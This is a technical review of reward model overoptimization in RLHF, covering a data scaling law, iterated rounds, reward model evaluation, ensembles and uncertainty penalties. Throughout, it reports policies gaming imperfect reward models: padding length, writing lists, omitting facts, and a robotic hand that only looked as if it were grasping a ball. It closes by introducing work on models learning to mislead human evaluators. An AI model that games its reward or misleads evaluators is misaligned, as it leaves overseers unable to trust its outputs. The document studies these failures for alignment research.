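The 2022 data sweep didn't produce a formula. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the largest gain in gold reward that a policy can achieve with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The budget should therefore grow in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one adds divergence without improving quality.

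The limit in $K$ is the square-root bound for Gaussian rewards. The limit in $M$ comes from counting how many responses the data can describe. Suppose a fixed collection of possible responses has independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant, and the policy has to choose among those.

1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. On average, at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to a given prompt.
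2. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward.
3. The best possible strategy therefore gains no more than the best of the relevant responses in the data, or zero if they are all below average.

Let $Z$ be the gain in the third step. For any positive $t$, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding averages for the relevant responses, which gives $(1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ as an upper limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$,

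$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the same expression as in the proof of the KL bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Choosing the best $t$ again and combining the two limits gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The next table uses $p = 0.01$, a value chosen for illustration, not measured. The last column gives the number of samples at which best-of-n sampling uses up the budget.

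| Comparisons M | Relevant responses, 2pM | Largest useful budget | Largest gain, in units of σ | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.6 nats | 2.3 | 34 |
| 4,800 | 96 | 4.6 nats | 3.0 | 260 |
| 38,400 | 768 | 6.6 nats | 3.6 | 2,100 |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 | 16,000 |

Collecting 500 times as much data raises the usable budget from 2.6 to 8.7 nats and the largest possible gain by about 84%. The budgets depend heavily on $p$, which nobody knows for a real dataset, but the increase depends on it much less. Once $2pM$ is well above 1, doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats to the budget whatever $p$ is. A developer who has found the peak for one dataset could therefore use the theory to estimate how much the peak would move with more data.

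The estimate would be rough, because the theory gives an upper limit that a developer may not reach. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower limit by constructing a favourable dataset. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking of that small set. In the lower limit, $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ replaces $\log(1+2pM)$, so the logarithm grows half as fast with each doubling of the data. They call the limits tight because the gains differ by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ is very large.

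The lower limit applies only if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4, which for $p = 0.01$ requires at least 80,000 comparisons, and real datasets may not be that large. At 300,000 comparisons, the lower limit corresponds to a budget of 2.0 nats and the upper limit to 8.7. The argument supports a budget that grows slowly with $M$, but it only loosely constrains the right budget for a particular dataset.

### Testing the data law

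Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a method much like the one from 2022. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The initial policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The responses were paired to give 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total.

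They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$, then fitted four curves to these peaks, each with two free coefficients. The table shows the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, using noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling with the smallest proxy.

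| Peak gold reward grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, so each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. It can hardly distinguish $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$, because the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the fit became looser, at 97.2% for best-of-n sampling with the 4-billion-parameter proxy.

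Aouad and colleagues also sampled labels according to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of them. The fits worsened to about 95% for the smallest proxy, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better than its square root. They suggest that the predicted pattern takes more data to appear when labels are noisy. The evidence for the exact formula is weakest for noisy labels, which are the more realistic case.

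The datasets grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of covering more prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The largest $n$ also corresponds to only 8.0 nats. If the gold reward for the biggest datasets would have peaked beyond that, their recorded peaks are too low, and growth with dataset size looks slower than it was.

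The advice about budgets has less support than the formula for gains. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so they didn't directly test whether the best budget grows like $\log M$. They also didn't use human labels, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a policy. This reproduces the ideal penalized policy but not the drift that comes with PPO.

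### Collecting comparisons in several rounds

Developers can also spread their comparisons over several rounds and fit a new reward model in each. Gao and colleagues predicted that $k$ rounds covering a total distance $d$ would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward.

The prediction comes from adding up the rounds. Each one treats the latest policy as a new starting point and covers a distance of $d/k$, so it adds

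$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

to the gold reward. Because $\log(d/k)$ equals $\log d - \log k$, the $k$ rounds together give the gold reward of a single round of distance $d$ plus $\beta d\log k$. The benefit comes entirely from the β term, because each new reward model starts again at the safe end of the curve. Fresh labels don't reduce the failures that Gao and colleagues attribute to α, such as ordinary noise in the scores.

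The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Later rounds could go better than this, because the reward model may have more data, or worse, because a heavily trained policy may be harder to improve. The derivation also assumes that distances add up, so that two rounds of distance 2 end at distance 4. Gao and colleagues base this on KL divergence growing with the square of the number of training steps, which makes its square root grow steadily. Distances would not add up if later rounds partly undid the changes from earlier ones.

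If each round stops at its own peak, every round adds the same amount, so four rounds should improve the model four times as much as one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds and found that most of their methods gained little after the third.

Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled one pair of new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The procedure closest to the derivation, in which each round continues from the last policy, did worst. Its policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after long training, which gives a new reward model less to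 learn from.

The best approach restarted from the initial policy in every round and trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Part of this improvement came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But the gold reward also held up much better when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so labels on the latest policy's responses helped even without more data.

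These results contradict the assumption of constant coefficients, at least for policies that have already overoptimized. They test the $\beta d\log k$ term less directly, because Wolf and colleagues didn't fit α and β in each round, and their rounds went well past the peak instead of covering a short distance. Stopping each round early might bring the results closer to the prediction. Until somebody tries this, restarting from the initial policy is safer, although it gives up the accumulated distance that the formula relies on.

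### Accuracy as a guide to robustness

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly. But a very accurate reward model can still fail under optimization. For example, a model might rank all responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst 0.1% at the top. About 0.2% of random pairs include one of those responses, so the model's accuracy is about 99.8%. Best-of-8 sampling would select a terrible response less than 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

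*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the highest-quality responses. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this because few test pairs come from that region. This may explain why *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies. It also found that some reward models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how much overoptimization they led to. This is evidence against choosing a reward model by its validation loss, though accuracy and loss are different measures.

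Razin and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that an accurate reward model can still make training slow. Suppose a policy chooses the better of two responses with probability $q$, and the reward model scores that response $\Delta$ higher than the other. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of choosing the better response is $q(1-q)\Delta$, and the variance of the scores is $q(1-q)\Delta^2$. Any positive $\Delta$ means the reward model ranks the pair correctly, but a tiny $\Delta$ makes both the slope and the variance tiny, so the policy barely improves with each training step.

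A developer could enlarge a small $\Delta$ by multiplying all the scores. This doesn't help when the policy's likely responses get similar scores and the large differences in score involve responses that the policy almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

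To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy comparisons, in which both responses came from the initial policy, and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured variance and accuracy.

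| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

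A 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained against each of these reward models. The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

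The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance and on-policy accuracy ranked the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so a developer choosing by either would have picked the same one. The squeezed model breaks the pattern because Razin and colleagues designed it to. Choosing by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have misled the developer, because the model of the five that scored highest on it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

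Variance also matters less over longer training. When Razin and colleagues trained against a proxy for long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained against the gold model, and it sometimes fell. More accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. High variance therefore speeds up training, and accuracy allows more of it before quality declines. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so variance doesn't affect it and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

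This difference between methods may explain some of the disagreement about benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better results in best-of-n sampling on coding and maths problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, can do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lag behind in PPO. Even among reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores did little to predict PPO results. Six of these models scored from 59.9 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

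Best-of-n results aren't always predictable from benchmark scores either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, ranked reward models by benchmark score and by the performance they produced. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two alternative benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below.

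*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced a benchmark in which the reward model has to rank a correct solution above many incorrect ones instead of just one. Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly. A proxy that overrates a few unusual responses is more likely to fail this test because each question includes many incorrect solutions that it might overrate.

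Another option is to measure the optimization curve itself. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) builds its metric on best-of-n curves because accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect reliability. This is close to the 2022 method and also requires someone to judge the selected responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal. One reason for caution is that a reward model that barely moves the policy will show little overoptimization but also little improvement, as the squeezed gold model illustrates.

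The most useful quick check of a reward model is probably its accuracy on responses from the developer's own policy, especially the best ones. A best-of-n curve on a few hundred prompts is a better test for choosing among the last few candidates. Developers still need to monitor real quality during reinforcement learning, because it produces responses that best-of-n sampling would almost never select.

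Some newer reward models first write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the response, and then use it to score the response. *Chasing the Tail* notes that this makes the scores easier to explain and lets developers improve them by using more computation per response, but it considers the approach too inefficient for large-scale training. It isn't obvious how the 2022 size trends would extend to these models. Every proxy in that experiment produced a score directly, so its parameter count captured most of the computation needed to use it, whereas the computation needed by a model that writes a rubric also depends on how much it writes. If a larger or slower reward model is impractical, developers can train several small ones and combine their scores.

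## Using several reward models instead of one

In 2022, a commenter on the forum post about the scaling laws asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better than one with 100 million. leogao guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if developers trained each one in the usual way on a different split or ordering of the data. He reasoned that "ensembling doesn't seem to work very well", but he had run few such experiments, wasn't very confident, and thought a more elaborate method might work.

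A policy can exploit a single reward model by finding a kind of response that the model overrates. An ensemble of, say, five reward models could make this harder if they make different mistakes, because a response that one model overrates will probably get ordinary scores from the others. How much an ensemble helps depends on how different the mistakes are and on how developers combine the scores.

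### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If $k$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with mean $\bar r$, the combined score is one of these:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance rule: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

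The minimum and the variance rule are conservative because they lower a response's score when the members disagree about it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the variance penalty and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Suppose five reward models score three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Their scores are similar for A and C but differ for B. C's true quality is only 0.2, so all five of its scores are too high.

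| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| B | 3.0, 0.5, 0.8, 2.6, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.924 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |

If A and B are the only candidates, the mean picks B because two members give it very high scores, while both conservative rules pick A. If C is also a candidate, all three rules pick it.

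No other rule could do better using these scores alone, because the five scores for C are what one would see if C really were worth about 2.0. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. Counting any part of a shared error as true quality leaves every member's score unchanged, so developers need outside evidence to detect the error.

The conservative rules also depend on the scale and zero point of the scores. With $\lambda = 0.5$, halving all the scores in the table makes the variance rule rank B above A, because the mean halves but the variance falls to a quarter. The zero point matters because reward model training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the first model scored everything 10 points lower on this prompt, it would give A −9 and B −7. Its score would then be the minimum for both responses, so the minimum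 rule would pick B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to roughly zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because shifting one model's scores changes every response's mean by the same amount.

### Five members that differ by seed

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. All five members of an ensemble had the same data and training settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

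In one version, the labels always matched the gold model's ranking. In the other, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They ran best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours on A100 processors.

With both clean and noisy labels, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with a higher gold reward than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

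These percentages compare gold rewards at the largest n, where a single model may already be past its peak. A developer could avoid that decline without an ensemble by choosing a smaller n, so the gain over a well-tuned single model is probably smaller. The more dependable benefit of an ensemble is that choosing too large an n does less harm.

Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the policy then improved much less. Also with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.1$. This suggests that the conservative rules helped by keeping the policy from moving towards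 responses that some members overrated, as it apparently did when trained on the mean.

The conservative rules still helped when Coste and colleagues used larger proxies or more data. They beat a single reward model even when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

Four members did noticeably better than three, while five did about as well as four. Adding members also makes the minimum more pessimistic. If the members' scores for a response are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. Too much pessimism can hold back learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests a pessimistic ensemble on a toy problem with 20 possible answers. Ensembles of every size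 found the best answer, but the one with three members performed best and larger ones learned more slowly.

### Members that differ in pretraining

The five reward models in that experiment all started from the same pretrained language model, so they had a lot in common before they were trained on any comparisons. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

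On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models of a given size scored almost the same. The 3-billion-parameter models ranked an average of 71.4% of the summarization pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse.

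Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Each member of a pretrain ensemble has its own pretraining run, while the members of a finetune ensemble share one, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summary selected by best-of-n sampling higher than one from the initial policy. The reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles used the mean rule.

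| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% |

The finetune ensemble therefore achieved less than half of the pretrain ensemble's improvement. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the responses. Its judgments confirmed the pretrain ensemble's advantage on summaries. On assistant dialogues, both kinds of ensemble beat single models under best-of-n sampling, but the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant.

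In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score often fell for policies trained against single reward models or finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, which suggests that those scores overstated the policies' quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues rate the conservative rules less favourably than Coste and colleagues do. They found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The size of the reward models may explain part of the difference. On summaries, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models, whose scores probably vary more from one training run to the next. Coste and colleagues mostly used even smaller models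 and saw some of their clearest gains with noisy labels, which also increase this variation.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what their trained policies wrote and found several habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent.

- In assistant dialogues, about 8% of the responses in the human comparison data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were.
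- Summaries became about twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to get one wrong.

These are real examples of response C. The labelers slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model in the ensemble continued to give higher scores for length far beyond the lengths in its training data. The habit of writing lists is harder to trace to the labels, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

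Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier work on ensembles, which found that disagreement among members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but understates it far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and penalizing disagreement then does not correct the error.

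This helps explain why the two teams reach different conclusions. Coste and colleagues' gold model supplied all the labels, so if it had scored lists too highly, lists would have counted as an improvement in the experiment. The flipped labels added errors, but flips made regardless of a response's content give no consistent advantage to lists or long answers. They mostly test whether an ensemble can cope with scattered errors, which averaging handles best. Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons labelled by people, whose preferences can bias every member of an ensemble in the same direction.

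### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

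$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of models with independent errors that would reduce the variance by the same amount. It can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many models a developer adds.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 5 models | Value of 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

Afrin and Shihab connect this to best-of-n sampling. If the average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the combined score of the selected response overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant error that affects all responses to the prompt equally. An ensemble worth 1.5 independent models divides $v$ by 1.5, so $\log n$ can grow by half without exceeding the single-model bound. For example, the bound is the same for choosing among 1,000 responses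 with the ensemble as for choosing among 100 with a single model. The KL divergence rises from 3.6 to 5.9 nats, which is a useful gain for best-of-n sampling. However, the bound doesn't directly determine where the gold reward peaks.

The figure of 1.5 is roughly what Afrin and Shihab measured for a panel of four reward models. They had no true quality scores, so they defined each member's error as the difference between its score and that of another reward model, the reference. If the reference is noisy, the estimate is too low, because the same noise enters all four differences and looks like a shared error. For example, if the four members have independent errors with variance 1 and the reference has independent noise with variance 1, the measured correlation between members' errors is 0.5, and the panel appears equivalent to 1.6 independent models instead of four. Afrin and Shihab propose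 cancelling the noise by using two references with unrelated errors, but they validated this only on simulated data.

They also compared combination rules on school maths problems with checkable answers. Five reward models chose among 32 answers from a language model with 360 million parameters. The mean rule selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The minimum, the variance rule and a rule that weights the models by their error correlations each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem. The best single model, chosen on separate data, reached 7.5%. The mean rule scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

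The test was small and hard. The language model got only 3% of its answers right, and for most problems all 32 answers were wrong. Even so, the results are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that using several reward models helps a little and that the choice of rule matters less.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models must score every response five times and keep all five models in memory. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *WARM* by merging the models into one. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and the exact starting checkpoint. Then they average each weight across the models.

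Averaging the weights of reward models works when they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because they stay close enough that a blend of two is at least as accurate as their separate accuracies would suggest. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks would normally produce a useless model. The method is therefore unsuited to Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles, the more effective kind, because their members have no common starting point.

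Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging their scores does. In their simplified two-layer model, each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability $p$. The feature's influence is proportional to $p$ when the scores of many runs are averaged, but to $p^2$ when the weights are averaged, because averaging weakens the feature in both layers. Averaging weights instead of scores therefore lowers the relative influence of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04. Features that only a few runs learn are often specific to particular mislabelled examples, so weight averaging should memorize fewer wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fit the swapped labels less closely than averaged scores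 did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

The same formula implies that weight averaging keeps anything that all the runs learn. If they all learn to reward length, $p$ is 1 and the averaged model rewards length as much as the individual models do.

In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training comparisons, so the win rate can't reveal errors in PaLM-L's preferences. Averaging the weights of more models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it, and going from six models to ten didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that this is because the last four models were less accurate. WARM also beat an ensemble that averaged reward models' scores. They limited that ensemble to two models to save computation,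 but WARM still did better in reinforcement learning when it also used only two.

Other methods save memory by sharing most of the network between members, but the more they share, the fewer ways the members have to differ. One method puts several output layers on a single network. Another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several specialized parts into one reward model, reviews some of these methods and cites a comparison in which the adapters were more effective against reward hacking.

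### Estimating uncertainty from one model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate a reward model's uncertainty without a second model. Just before its output, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and multiplies these by learned weights to get the score. Zhang and colleagues assume that the embedding is reliable and that most of the error comes from the final weights. They define the uncertainty of a response with embedding $e$ as

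$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the training comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $b$ and $c$ are constants.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, the training data consist of 99 responses with embedding (1, 0), and $c$ is 1. Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, while one at (0, 1), a direction absent from the training data, has an uncertainty of $b$. A developer can compute $M^{-1}$ once after training, so the estimate adds little computation for each new response.

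This measure rises with distance from the training data even if several reward models would extrapolate in the same way, in which case disagreement within an ensemble would stay small. It may therefore detect some of the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles missed. It can't detect a mistake that the labelers made consistently, because plentiful data make the uncertainty small whether or not the labels are right. The proof that $U$ bounds the reward model's error also assumes an infinitely wide network.

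Zhang and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from each response's score, as the variance rule does. The other, called AdvPO, finds the plausible set of final weights that gives the policy as a whole the lowest score, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing every response separately. To keep it from becoming too cautious, they also measure the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. In tests judged by GPT-4 and people, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on summaries and by 31% to 20% on assistant dialogues, with the rest tied. Part of the lead on summaries came from the references, since it shrank to 55% against 39% when PPO used them too.

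### Several small models or one large one

Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are cheaper because a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model, while an ensemble only needs several rounds of fine-tuning. This holds for a developer who already has the largest pretrained model available. Other developers can fine-tune a larger open model without paying for its pretraining, and running it takes about as much memory and computation as running an ensemble with the same total number of parameters. For example, five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, the same as one 35-billion-parameter model, and scoring a response with all five takes roughly as much computation as scoring it with the larger model.

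Pretrain ensembles lose the compute savings unless someone else has done the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but these have at most 3 billion parameters. Developers could instead combine reward models built on different companies' language models, which might make their errors less alike. Afrin and Shihab's panels drew on three model families, but both of their two-member panels came from a single family, so the results can't show whether mixing families helps.

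Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing leogao's guess. They compared methods that use one 7-billion-parameter reward model with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models under the variance rule. In a test with a gold model, the ensemble's disagreement predicted the gap between proxy and gold reward less well than the single model's uncertainty estimate did. On summaries, this was still true when the ensemble had five small models instead of three.

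The ensemble wasn't compared directly with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, but both were compared with the same two opponents. The table shows each opponent's lead over each model, which is the opponent's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Opponent | Task | Lead over one ordinary 7B model | Lead over three 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model with penalty | Dialogues | 6.5 | 8.5 |
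| 7B model with penalty | Summaries | 20 | 38 |
| AdvPO | Dialogues | 11 | 12.5 |
| AdvPO | Summaries | 57 | 57 |

The ensemble had 9 billion parameters in total, but it did about as well as the ordinary larger model in three of the four cases and clearly worse in one. This indirect comparison is weak evidence in favor of using a single larger model. The ensemble's members were also built from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the Llama models, so their base models may have differed from the larger model's in quality as well as size.

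leogao's general claim that ensembling doesn't work very well has not held up. Coste and colleagues used almost exactly the naive method that he described, and their ensembles nearly always beat a single member of the same size. His guess about ten small models and one large one may still be right, though the results so far suggest a modest disadvantage for the small models at most, not a large one. None of these experiments compared ten 10-million-parameter models with one 100-million-parameter model. The evidence is also thin for reward models as large as the biggest open ones, since Zhang and colleagues left tests at around 70 billion parameters to future work.

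## Testing for failures that a gold reward model cannot show

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members learned from the same labels, and the 2022 experiment can't detect such an error. On the forum, leogao listed this problem as one of three gaps between the score that RLHF optimizes and what people want.

- The train-test gap: the reward model, and the policies that developers train with it, are less reliable on text unlike the training data.
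- The data-RM gap: the reward model doesn't capture its training comparisons perfectly.
- The intent-data gap: the comparisons don't perfectly reflect what people want. For example, labelers may prefer a response that only looks good given what they can see.

The 2022 experiment includes the data-RM gap because the proxies reproduce the gold model's labels imperfectly, and the train-test gap because optimization moves the policy's responses away from those in the training comparisons. But the prompts come from the same source throughout, so the curves don't show how a policy behaves on new kinds of requests.

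The experiment excludes the intent-data gap by construction. Let $\Delta P$ be the gain in proxy reward during optimization, $\Delta G$ the gain in gold reward, and $\Delta W$ the gain in what people actually want. Then

$$\Delta P - \Delta W = (\Delta P - \Delta G) + (\Delta G - \Delta W)$$

The curves measure the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. The gap between the gold reward and what people want is zero in the experiment, because the gold reward stands in for what people want. With human labelers, the gap between their judgments and what people want could be large, and a plot of proxy and gold reward would look the same either way. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

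A commenter asked whether regularization, including KL penalties, might be a general solution to Goodhart's law. leogao answered that it probably helps a lot but fails if the data are wrong, or if the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. If labelers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a tight KL limit restricts how confident the policy's answers become, but confident answers still get a higher reward.

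### When evaluators approve wrong answers

To measure the intent-data gap, researchers need tasks with known answers that evaluators can still get wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

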